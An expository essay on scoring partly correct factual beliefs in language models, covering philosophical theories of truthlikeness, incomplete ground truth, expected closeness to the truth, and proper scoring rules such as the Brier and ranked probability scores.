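# Evaluating partly correct factual beliefs in AI systems

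## What it means for a belief to be partly correct

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who believes it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who believes it has nine billion. Someone who believes only that the number is between seven and nine is right, but knows less than someone who can name the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) opens its discussion of closeness to the truth with this example, to show that some true beliefs are closer to the whole truth than other true beliefs, and some false beliefs are closer than other false ones. The false belief that there are nine planets may even be worth more than some true beliefs, such as the belief that the number is either less than or greater than nine.

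The same difficulty arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual test compares a model's answer with an answer key and records a one or a zero. "Nine" and "nine billion" both earn zero. "Between seven and nine" could earn either mark, depending on whether the writer of the key thought of it. Over thousands of questions, a model that always misses by a little gets the same total as one that makes up its answers. The difference matters to anyone who relies on those answers, and *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that what models believe about the world may shape what they say and do as much as it does for people.

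### Four ways of being partly correct

A belief about a quantity can be partly correct by being close to the true value. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) asked models to date events taken from Wikipedia's pages on individual years, and measured how far each predicted date was from the true one. The worst prediction was off by more than 300 years, but a count of exact matches would score it the same as one that was off by a single year. Measuring closeness requires a scale, such as years, metres or number of planets. There is no obvious scale for the error when a model names the wrong author for a novel.

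A belief can also be right at a coarser granularity, or level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, though the first is more specific. They also asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958, which was the correct year. The model had apparently learned the year and made up the day and month, perhaps because birth dates usually include them.

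An answer can be partly correct in one of these two ways but not the other. For someone born on 1 January 1958, the answer "31 December 1957" is only one day off but has the wrong day, month and year. The answer "30 December 1958" has the right year but is almost twelve months off. Which answer is better depends on what the date is used for.

Some partly correct beliefs are compound, with some parts right and others wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, gives the example of an answer that says Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a professional Go player, and that it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov that year, but at chess. A model's biography of a minor politician can combine dozens of claims in this way, and how many are correct depends partly on how one divides the text into claims.

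A belief can also have the right direction but too little strength. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.7 that there are eight planets and another has a credence of 0.55. Both favor the truth but fall short of the certainty that the facts would warrant, though the first is closer. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) describes two main approaches to judging accuracy. One orders propositions by their closeness to the truth. The other computes a Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities someone assigns and what turned out to be the case.

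An answer can be partly correct in more than one of these ways, and its wording may not make clear which. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example of a model that dates Albert Einstein's birth to "probably March 10, 1879". He was born on March 14. The reader can't tell from "probably" whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year.

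### Neither vagueness nor probability

Partial correctness is different from vagueness, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. The claim that he is exactly 178 cm tall is precise and clearly false, but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague and not clearly false, but it is further from the whole truth about his height. Partial correctness also differs from probability. The claim that there are zero or more planets is certain but nearly worthless. *Expected Truthlikeness*, from the same encyclopedia, observes that "seven planets" is known to be false, and so has a probability of zero, but is still closer to the truth than some claims known to be true.

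The forum essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* defends a single scale of "degrees of truth" for partly correct beliefs. It counts both vague descriptions and approximations, such as the claim that a grocery store is 500 metres away, as "kinda true". A commenter replied that the useful question about the store is how large the error is in metres. That seems right to me for measurement, whether or not it holds up as philosophy, because an error in metres gives a walker information that "80 per cent true" does not.

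TruthfulQA shows the problem with scoring truth on a single scale. Lin and colleagues gave every answer a truth score between 0 and 1, which they said could be read as the probability that the statement is true. Their evaluators chose among 13 labels, each with a fixed score. The answer that a smashed mirror "will shatter into a million pieces" gets 0.9, but the missing 0.1 reflects exaggeration, not a 10 per cent chance that the mirror won't break. The Deep Blue answer gets 0.1 because it mixes true and false claims. A true answer with a hedge in front gets 0.8, and "I have no comment" gets 1.0 because it asserts nothing false. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether an answer exaggerated, mixed true and false claims, or hedged. This does little harm to the paper's main results, which only split answers at 0.5 and rate informativeness separately.

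### Beliefs and world models

An AI system's beliefs are what it treats as true. Researchers infer them indirectly, from three kinds of evidence. The simplest is the model's answers. The second is probability. A model can state a probability when asked, or researchers can compute one from the likelihood the model assigns to each candidate answer, as Lin and colleagues did for a multiple-choice version of their test. The third is internal activity, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to infer from those numbers whether the model represents a statement as true.

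Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity behind several kinds of output. They ask a model about the same case in different ways, such as by requesting a probability, a decision or a bet, and test whether one number between 0 and 1 predicts all the responses. They leave open the philosophical dispute over whether such a number should be called a "belief". They also distinguish the model (its trained weights) from an instance (those weights plus the text of a particular conversation). For example, a chatbot that has just read a news report may hold a belief only in that conversation.

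"World model" has several meanings. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution and a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A planner can use this function to try out a course of action before taking it. Every language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far and the action is the choice of the next word or word fragment, so meeting it doesn't show whether the model has its facts right. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network contains a world model if some simple function turns its internal activity into a simplified picture of the world. For example, the activity of a robot vacuum cleaner's network might yield the robot's position on a floor plan. A program that plays back every tic-tac-toe position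 from a lookup table would predict perfectly without having a world model in this sense.

For scoring factual beliefs, it is useful to define a system's world model broadly, as all its beliefs about some domain and how they fit together. Comparing beliefs can expose an error that no single belief reveals. For example, if a model holds that Einstein was born in 1879, died in 1955 and lived to be 60, arithmetic alone shows that at least one of these beliefs is wrong.

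### When the truth is incomplete

Ground truth is the actual facts. A reference is the record that an evaluator uses in their place, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia or a set of search results. Scores measure agreement with the reference, which can differ from the ground truth even when it contains no errors. For example, Ellinger and Groh took birth and death dates from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which gives only a year or century for some ancient people. They accept answers that are less precise than the record, but count more precise answers as incorrect because the record cannot confirm the extra detail, even if that detail is true.

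Ground truth can be incomplete, or out of the evaluator's reach, in six ways:

- Nobody recorded the fact, or no record survives. Human knowledge of history is uneven, with more on Western societies and recent periods, as *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* notes. That test draws on Seshat, a databank covering 600 historical societies, and grades the evidence as well as the fact: according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, the possible answers are that a characteristic was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. Jakob Hauser, the test's first author, told PsyPost, in *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*, that this distinction between proof and inference was a key component.
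- The fact is on record somewhere, but the reference lacks it. Yona and colleagues imagine a key that gives the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama as "Barbican Centre" or "The Barbican". A model that answers "London" is right, and the key marks it wrong.
- The matter is not yet settled. Lin and colleagues use the question of who won the 2032 presidential election to illustrate this, and there "I have no comment" earns full marks for informativeness too.
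- Experts disagree. *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026) pairs a factual with a revisionist account of 500 contested events from 45 countries. The reference takes a side, which is defensible where the contest is mainly public and the facts are established. Where specialists themselves are split, a key that takes a side would reward a model for joining one camp.
- The fact changes. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives each fact an interval of validity and sets questions at dates inside and outside it. A whole year can straddle a change, so that a claim about that year is neither simply right nor simply wrong, while a claim about one day in it is one or the other. Pluto is an odder case, because the definition of a planet changed and the solar system did not.
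- The evaluator cannot check. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from pairs for 100 questions, and the choices differed from theirs on 7 of them. They suspected that about half of these were real disagreements and the rest slips by someone who spent less than two minutes on each question. Checking a claim in a specialist field can take far longer than that, or need training that the evaluator does not have.

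The same reply can deserve a high or a low mark depending on why the information is missing. "Nobody knows" is the best possible answer when no one wrote down a person's birthday, but a poor one when the birthday is merely missing from Wikidata. An evaluator who sees only an empty database field cannot tell these cases apart.

### Scoring one system and ranking two

Evaluators need to give a single system a score that shows how far its beliefs are from the truth, even without another system for comparison. They also need to rank two systems that are wrong in different ways.

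Ranking partly correct beliefs can be hard even when the truth is known. Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. Suppose one model's answer is 10 March 1879 and another's is the 1870s. If only the exact date counts, both fail. If any true answer counts, the second model wins, because the first model's answer is false. If closeness to the true date counts, the first wins, because it is four days off, while the middle of the decade is more than four years off. Each rule is reasonable, and choosing among them requires a judgement about which errors matter.

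An evaluator can sometimes rank two wrong answers by how close they are to the truth without knowing enough to score either one. An astronomer who knew only that there were between seven and ten planets could not say exactly how far off an answer of six was, because the error could be anywhere from one planet to four. But she could say that six was closer than twenty, since twenty is off by at least ten.

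## Theories of closeness to the truth

Philosophers began to study closeness to the truth in the early 1960s to explain how science makes progress. Scientists have refuted and replaced most past theories, and they will probably replace today's theories too. If all of these theories are false, science can have made progress only by moving closer to the truth. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them, was the first to try to define what "closer" means.

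Truthlikeness, also called verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about a question, which is the question's most specific true answer. A claim can fall short of the whole truth by being false, or by being true but uninformative.

### Popper's definition

Popper compared claims by their logical consequences. "There are nine planets" entails the true statement that there are fewer than a hundred planets, and the false statement that there are more than eight. On his definition, claim A is at least as close to the truth as claim B if every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A, and every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B. A is closer than B if, in addition, A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false one that A lacks.

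This works well for true claims. They have no false consequences, so if one true claim entails another, the first is closer to the truth. "Between seven and nine planets" is closer than "zero or more", and the whole truth is closest.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition fails for false claims, because it never makes one closer to the truth than another. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, also credits John Harris, and states the result as a rule that a theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, set out the proof in two halves. The claims "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" can stand in for any two false claims.

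"Nine" has a true consequence that "nine billion" lacks, namely that there are fewer than a hundred planets. It also has false consequences, such as "there are more than eight planets". Combining the two gives "there are more than eight planets and fewer than a hundred", which is false and follows from "nine". It doesn't follow from "nine billion", because then "fewer than a hundred" would follow as well. The extra true consequence therefore gives "nine" a false consequence that "nine billion" lacks, so "nine" fails Popper's second condition.

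The other half of the argument starts from a false consequence of "nine billion" that "nine" lacks, namely that there are more than a thousand planets. In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if there are nine planets, there are more than a thousand" is true. This statement follows from "nine billion", which entails its second part. It doesn't follow from "nine", because "nine" would then entail that there are more than a thousand planets. So "nine" lacks a true consequence that "nine billion" has, and it also fails Popper's first condition. The same argument applies to any two false claims, so any advantage one has over the other brings a matching disadvantage.

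A false claim, however nearly right, also cannot be closer to the truth than a trivial truth such as "The number of planets is zero or more", because the trivial truth has no false consequences.

Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) finds it disappointing that Popper responded by saying that a precise definition of verisimilitude was not necessary. Popper was also tempted to ignore false consequences and compare claims by their true consequences alone. This avoids the proof, but it ranks false claims as closer to the truth just for being bolder. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" has every true consequence of "there are nine planets" and some more, such as "either the planets are made of green cheese or there are eight of them", which is true only because there are eight. Anyone who knew that a theory was false could bring it closer to the truth, by this measure,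 by adding any claim that didn't already follow from it. Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

### Content and consequences

Tichý tested definitions on a small example, which most later authors have kept. The weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. These three traits combine into eight possible states, which philosophers call worlds. In the example, it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A complete description allows one world, "cold" allows four, and "hot or cold" allows all eight.

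Popper's method of counting goes badly wrong in this example because it gives the same result for every false complete description, however many errors the description contains. There are seven such descriptions, from "hot, rainy and still", with one error, to "cold, dry and still", with three. Each has exactly 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, if logically equivalent statements count once.

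Philosophers have tried three kinds of repair. The content approach stays closest to Popper and considers only whether a claim is true and how much it rules out. Miller's *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance* (1977) measures the distance between two theories by the possible worlds on which they disagree. "Cold" wrongly allows four worlds and wrongly excludes the true one, so it disagrees with the truth on five. "Cold, dry and still" wrongly allows one and excludes the true one, so it disagrees on two. The description that is wrong about everything therefore counts as closer to the truth than the one that makes a single error. Miller proved that whenever one false theory entails another, the theory that entails the other counts as closer, and wrote that there were "plenty of reasons for being unhappy" with it. The approach also doesn't distinguish "ten planets" from "ten billion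 planets", because both are false and rule out about equally much.

The consequence approach keeps Popper's idea of weighing true consequences against false ones, but counts only the relevant ones. The proof against Popper relied on odd compound statements, such as the "if" statement about nine planets, which mostly count the same facts again. The simplest version, which Gustavo Cevolani, Vincenzo Crupi and Roberto Festa proposed in 2011, counts only the basic traits. A claim's score is the number of traits it gets right minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the total number of traits. "Cold, rainy and windy" scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. "Cold, dry and windy" scores −0.33, and "cold, dry and still" scores −1. Evaluators do something similar when they split a long answer into separate claims and check each one.

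This simple score can give a true claim and a false one the same result. "Hot or rainy" is true and somewhat informative, but it scores zero because it doesn't entail that it is hot or that it is rainy. "Cold or dry or still", which rules out the truth and nothing else, also scores zero. In *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, Cevolani and Festa (2018) instead give a claim credit for making a true trait more likely. "Hot or rainy" allows six worlds, four of them hot, so it raises the share of hot worlds from a half to two thirds. They double this gain, so that a trait the claim entails earns 1, and average over the three traits. "Hot or rainy" gains a third for heat, a third for rain and nothing for wind, so it scores 0.22. "Cold or dry or still" scores −0.14.

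Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts but not for consequence-accounts*, use a wider set of relevant consequences, which includes "or" statements about the traits. Their method ranks false claims sensibly, placing "hot and dry" closer to the truth than "dry", and "dry" closer than "cold and dry". It differs from Cevolani and Festa's over some true claims. For example, "hot or dry" entails the weaker "hot or dry or windy". Schurz and Weingartner's formula scores the stronger claim higher (1/6 against 1/9), while Cevolani and Festa's scores the weaker one higher (0.05 against 0). In Cevolani and Festa's formula, "hot or dry" supports one true trait and one false trait equally, so the two cancel out, and adding "or windy" supports another true trait.

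### Likeness between worlds

The likeness approach starts from how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Tichý and Risto Hilpinen developed it independently in the 1970s. In the weather example, the distance between two worlds is the number of traits on which they differ. Three worlds differ from the actual one on one trait, three on two traits, and one on all three.

Schurz (2021), in *Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta-inductive probability optimization*, describes the contrast with the consequence approach as one between treating a statement as a conjunction of parts and treating it as a disjunction of possibilities. "Hot and rainy" can be read as two pieces of information or as two worlds that the speaker has left open.

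A complete description allows only one possible world, so its distance from the truth is the distance of that world from the actual one. Most claims allow several worlds at different distances, and philosophers disagree about how to combine them. Hilpinen used the distance of the closest world to measure how near a claim is to being true, and the distance of the furthest as a rough measure of how informative it is. One claim is closer to the truth than another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. This leaves many pairs of claims unranked, and a false claim still can never rank closer to the truth than a true one.

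Numerical measures of distance remove both limits. Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested averaging the smallest and largest distances among the worlds a claim allows (min-max). Tichý, and later Graham Oddie, averaged the distances of all those worlds. Niiniluoto later combined the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances (min-sum), because the sum grows as a claim allows more worlds and so reflects how uninformative the claim is. In the table below, lower scores are closer to the truth. The raw min-sum column averages the smallest distance and the sum. The rescaled column first divides the smallest distance by 3 and the sum by 12, their maximum values.

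| Claim | True? | Distances of the worlds it allows | Average | Min-max | Min-sum, raw | Min-sum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Hot and dry | No | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
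| Hot or cold | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Cold | No | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Cold, dry and windy | No | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| At least two of hot, rainy and windy, or none | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| All of hot, rainy and windy, or at most one | Yes | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.38 |

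On all four measures, the false claim "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth than the empty truth "hot or cold", a result that Popper's original definition ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point by comparing "hot, rainy and still" with "hot", but that example depends on an arithmetic error. It gives averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but its own sums of 4 and 8, over four worlds each, give 1.0 and 2.0. With the correct averages, "hot, rainy and still" only ties with "hot".

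The average and min-max agree on the first ten rows, so only the last two help in choosing between them. "At least two, or none" allows mostly worlds that are nearly right, plus the worst one. "All, or at most one" allows the true world, but the rest are mostly or entirely wrong. Min-max gives both claims 1.5 because it depends only on the closest and farthest worlds. The average gives them 1.2 and 1.8, which seems more reasonable.

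Raw min-sum brings back a form of the child's play problem. It gives "cold, dry and still" a distance of 3.0 from the truth and "cold" a distance of 4.5, so adding two more errors to "cold" reduces its measured distance. Rescaling with equal weights corrects this, giving distances of 0.63 and 0.50. But if the sum has more than about 62 per cent of the total weight, "cold, dry and still" again comes out closer than "cold".

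Cevolani and Festa prove that their score always ranks claims in the same order as Tichý and Oddie's average. Tichý and Oddie count the traits that are right in each world and average the counts. Cevolani and Festa find the share of worlds in which each trait is right. Both methods add up the same table of right and wrong traits, one by rows and the other by columns. This is some evidence for the average, since people reached it from two different starting points.

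### The extension problem

Philosophers call the choice among these measures the extension problem, because each measure is a different way to extend distances between worlds to distances between claims and the truth. Schurz and Weingartner consider this problem the main defect of the likeness approach. They object, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there are many ways to extend the distances and apparently no objective way to choose among them.

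Oddie's answer is to look for principles that only one measure can satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* gives the three that he proposed in 2013:

- If all the worlds that a claim allows are equally far from the truth, the claim is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing one of those worlds with a closer one never moves the claim further away.
- The size of the change depends only on how far away the old and new worlds are, and on how many worlds the claim allows.

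Averaging is the only measure that satisfies all three. If some worlds count for more than others, it becomes a weighted average.

Min-sum breaks the first principle. The claim that exactly two of the three traits hold allows three worlds, each with one error, so its average distance is 1, the same as for "hot, rainy and still". But raw min-sum gives the "exactly two" claim 2, because it is less specific. Someone who wants specificity to count among false claims too will not accept the first principle, so the argument won't persuade them.

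Averaging also has a drawback. Popper thought that a more informative true claim should always be closer to the truth than a less informative one, but averaging doesn't guarantee this. "All, or at most one" is true and rules out three worlds, yet its average distance from the truth is 1.8, greater than the 1.5 for "hot or cold", which rules out nothing. Min-sum always satisfies Popper's principle.

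The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the principle using the number of planets, which is 8. The false claims that the number is between 10 and 20, between 11 and 20, and so on up to exactly 20 become more specific but move further from the truth. Adding "or 8" to each claim makes them all true, so the sequence runs from "8, or between 10 and 20" to "8, or between 11 and 20", and eventually to "8 or 20". The entry argues that it would be odd if these true claims moved steadily towards the truth while the corresponding false ones moved steadily away.

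The example only partly supports averaging. The average distance rises from 6.4 for "8, or between 10 and 20" to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", as the argument requires, but then falls to 6.0 for "8 or 20", because the true number is now one of only two being averaged. The example still casts doubt on Popper's principle, because some of the steps do seem to lead away from the truth. But averaging can't perfectly explain the judgement that the sequence gets steadily worse.

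Some have tried to prove that no measure could satisfy everyone. *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen, 2007) adapts a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands. The paper replaces the voters with content and likeness, and concludes that any apparent compromise between the two favors one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the paper defines both approaches too narrowly, leaving Popper's own proposal out of the content approach and Tichý's average out of the likeness approach.

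In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie (2013) found that the approaches are compatible, "but only just", and that combining them has too many drawbacks. A measure that averages distances and also respects Popper's principle can rank no false claim above the least informative truth, a problem that helped lead to the rejection of Popper's definition. Schurz and Weingartner maintain that the conflict arises only for accounts built on possible worlds, and that accounts built on consequences avoid it. Cevolani and Festa's result weakens this defence, since they built their score from consequences and it still violates Popper's principle. The defence may hold for Schurz and Weingartner's own formula, which respects the principle in the "hot or dry" example.

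### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

David Miller raised the best-known objection to the likeness approach. All its measures count errors, and the number of errors depends on the terms used to describe the world. Miller called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new terms describe the same eight states as the old ones.

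| Weather | In the old terms | Errors | In the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Forecast A is the closest of the three to the truth in the old terms and the furthest from it in the new ones. Closeness to the truth therefore changes with the vocabulary, even though all four descriptions keep their truth values.

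Logic alone doesn't show that "rainy" is simple and "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound. Someone who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan", and argue that "rainy" was the artificial compound.

One of the two standard replies is that some traits are real features of the world and others are not, whatever language people speak. Scientists would have to find out which are real, perhaps by seeing which take part in cause and effect. Rain makes streets wet, for example, while "Minnesotan" weather as such seems to cause nothing. This reply makes closeness to the truth hard to estimate. If someone learns only that it is raining, and knows that heat, rain and wind are the real traits, they can tell that Forecast A is closer than Forecast B, because the forecasts differ only about rain. They can't conclude this if they don't know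 which traits are real. They could assign probabilities to the candidate sets of traits and average over them, but this adds more uncertainty.

The other reply, which Tichý gave in 1978, is that the two vocabularies don't express the same claims. On this view, a possible state is partly defined by which other states lie next to it. "Hot, rainy and windy" is one change away from "cold, rainy and windy", but their supposed translations are three changes apart, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction, but two groups of forecasters with the same instruments could then end up at different distances from the truth merely because they think in different terms. Physicists can state classical mechanics using mass and position, or using mass and momentum, and most would consider these the same theory.

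Dates raise a version of Miller's problem, since an answer can be one day off and still have the wrong day, month and year. Counting the days between the dates and counting the wrong parts are both ordinary ways to describe the error, so banning strange words like "Minnesotan" doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator should say which description a ranking uses, because the ranking may depend on it.

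### Estimating closeness when the truth is unknown

Some philosophers have argued that these theories have no practical use, because measuring how close a claim is to the truth requires knowing the truth, and people who already know it don't need the measurement.

Learning a truth can move someone further from the whole truth if they already believe something false. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 planets or 100. There are 8, so the two answers are off by 1 and 92, and the average error is 46.5. They then learn, correctly, that there are more than 7. Now they believe that there are 100, and the error is 92.

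Niiniluoto's response works better. Doctors, engineers and gamblers estimate quantities that they can't observe, and an evaluator can estimate closeness to the truth in the same way. The method is to list the possible truths, work out how far a claim would be from each, and average these distances, weighting each by the probability of that possibility on the evidence. As a formula:

expected distance of A = Σ P(Cᵢ given the evidence) × (distance of A from Cᵢ)

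Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the possible complete truths, and Σ is the sum over all of them. Philosophers usually state the formula in terms of closeness instead of distance and call the result expected truthlikeness.

Suppose a historian has an undated letter. The handwriting and contents leave three possible years: 1890 with a probability of 0.4, 1891 with 0.3, and 1900 with 0.3. If someone dates the letter to 1892, the error is 2 years, 1 year or 8 years, depending on which year is right. The expected error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 8, or 3.5 years. The table gives the same calculation for other answers. For "the 1890s", it uses the average error over the ten years from 1890 to 1899.

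| Answer | Probability that it is true | Expected error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 1890 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 1892 | 0 | 3.5 |
| The 1890s | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 1900 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

"1892" has the smallest expected error, even though it is certainly wrong. It does better than "1900", which has a 30 per cent chance of being exactly right, and "the 1890s", which is probably true. So the historian can use expected error to rank the answers without knowing the letter's date.

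The ranking is only as reliable as the historian's probabilities. A colleague who reads the same evidence differently might give 1900 a probability of 0.8 and the other two years 0.1 each. The expected error of "1892" rises to 6.7 years and that of "1900" falls to 1.9, so the order reverses. If the real date is 1875, which neither of them considered, "1892" is 17 years off, and neither calculation includes that possibility.

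Some comparisons need no probabilities, such as the astronomer's comparison of six planets with twenty. Similarly, "1892" is closer than "1950" to all three candidate years. Such comparisons are reliable as long as the true answer is among the candidates.

The estimate also depends on how one solves the extension problem. If an answer's distance is that of its closest year instead of the average, "the 1890s" has no error when the letter is from 1890 or 1891, and an error of one year when it is from 1900. Its expected error drops from 4.6 years to 0.3, and it moves from fourth place to first. Describing the possibilities differently, as Miller did with the weather, can also change the result.

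These examples use the evaluator's probabilities. Scoring a believer's own credences, for instance with the Brier score, is a different task.

More evidence can bring the estimate of a claim's closeness to the truth to the right value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model, based on the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work, in which everything in the universe belongs to one of a finite number of kinds. Each possible truth is a list of the kinds that exist, and all the lists start out equally probable. As observations accumulate without revealing a new kind, the probability of the list that contains exactly the observed kinds approaches 1. If every kind that exists is eventually observed, the expected closeness of any claim approaches its actual closeness. But if one kind is never observed, the evaluator becomes more and more certain of a list that omits it, and the estimate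 approaches the closeness each claim would have if that list were the truth.

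## Scoring probabilities, and the conflict with closeness to the truth

Evaluators can also score an AI system's own credences. A scoring rule assigns the credences a number by comparing them with the truth, so evaluators can use it only on questions whose answers they know.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 in a true claim scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and a credence of 0.55 scores about 0.20. For a question with more possible answers, the evaluator lists answers of which exactly one is true (a partition), squares the difference for each answer, and adds the results.

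The logarithmic score uses only the credence in the true answer, and equals minus the natural logarithm of that credence. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.36 and one of 0.55 scores 0.60, so lower is better here too. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no maximum, so a system that gives the true answer a credence of zero even once has an infinite average score, however well it does on everything else.

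Both scores are proper, which means that a system can expect its best score by reporting the credences it actually holds. The proof for the Brier score on one yes-or-no question is short. Suppose a system's credence in a claim is p and it reports q. It should expect the claim to be true with probability p, so its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

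(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q appears only in the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Any report other than p therefore has a worse expected score.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, a system with a credence of 0.7 would have an expected gap of 0.42 if it reported 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reported 1. This matters even when the system doesn't adjust its reports to improve its score. If 70 per cent of a set of claims were true, the plain gap would rank a system that was certain of them all above one that gave each a credence of 0.7.

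### Calibration and resolution

The average Brier score over many claims combines several things. Suppose a system judges ten claims and uses only two credences.

| Credence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's credence and its share of true claims, averaged over all ten claims. Both gaps are 0.1, so the error is 0.01. Resolution measures how well the system separates true claims from false ones. It is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share of 0.5, averaged the same way. Both gaps are 0.3, so resolution is 0.09. The last part, usually called uncertainty, depends only on the questions. It is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.25.

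average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17

A system that gave every claim a credence of 0.5 would have perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.25. So good calibration doesn't show that a system knows much. The uncertainty term also makes it hard to compare Brier scores from different tests. If 95 per cent of the claims in a test are true, a system that answers 0.95 every time scores 0.05. That is much better than 0.17, even though the system doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

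The split is exact when all the claims in a group have the same credence, and approximate when evaluators group nearby credences, such as those from 0.6 to 0.7.

### Scores for ordered answers

The Brier and logarithmic scores do not depend on how far the wrong answers are from the truth. Suppose system X assigns a credence of 0.6 to the solar system having eight planets and 0.4 to it having nine, while system Y assigns 0.6 to eight and 0.4 to ten. X is closer to the truth, but both systems get the same score under either rule.

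| System | Credence in 7, 8, 9, 10 | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The ranked probability score in the last column does separate X and Y. It replaces "How many planets are there?" with yes-or-no questions about whether there are at most seven, at most eight, and at most nine, then adds up the Brier scores. X and Y both give "at most eight" a credence of 0.6 when the truth is 1, so each gets a penalty of 0.16. X is correctly certain that there are at most nine, so it gets no penalty for that question. Y gives "at most nine" a credence of only 0.6 and gets another penalty of 0.16. The score is proper because it is a sum of proper scores.

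For beliefs about a quantity that can take any value, the continuous ranked probability score does the same for every possible threshold. If F(x) is the system's credence that the quantity is at most x, the score is

∫ (F(x) − T(x))² dx

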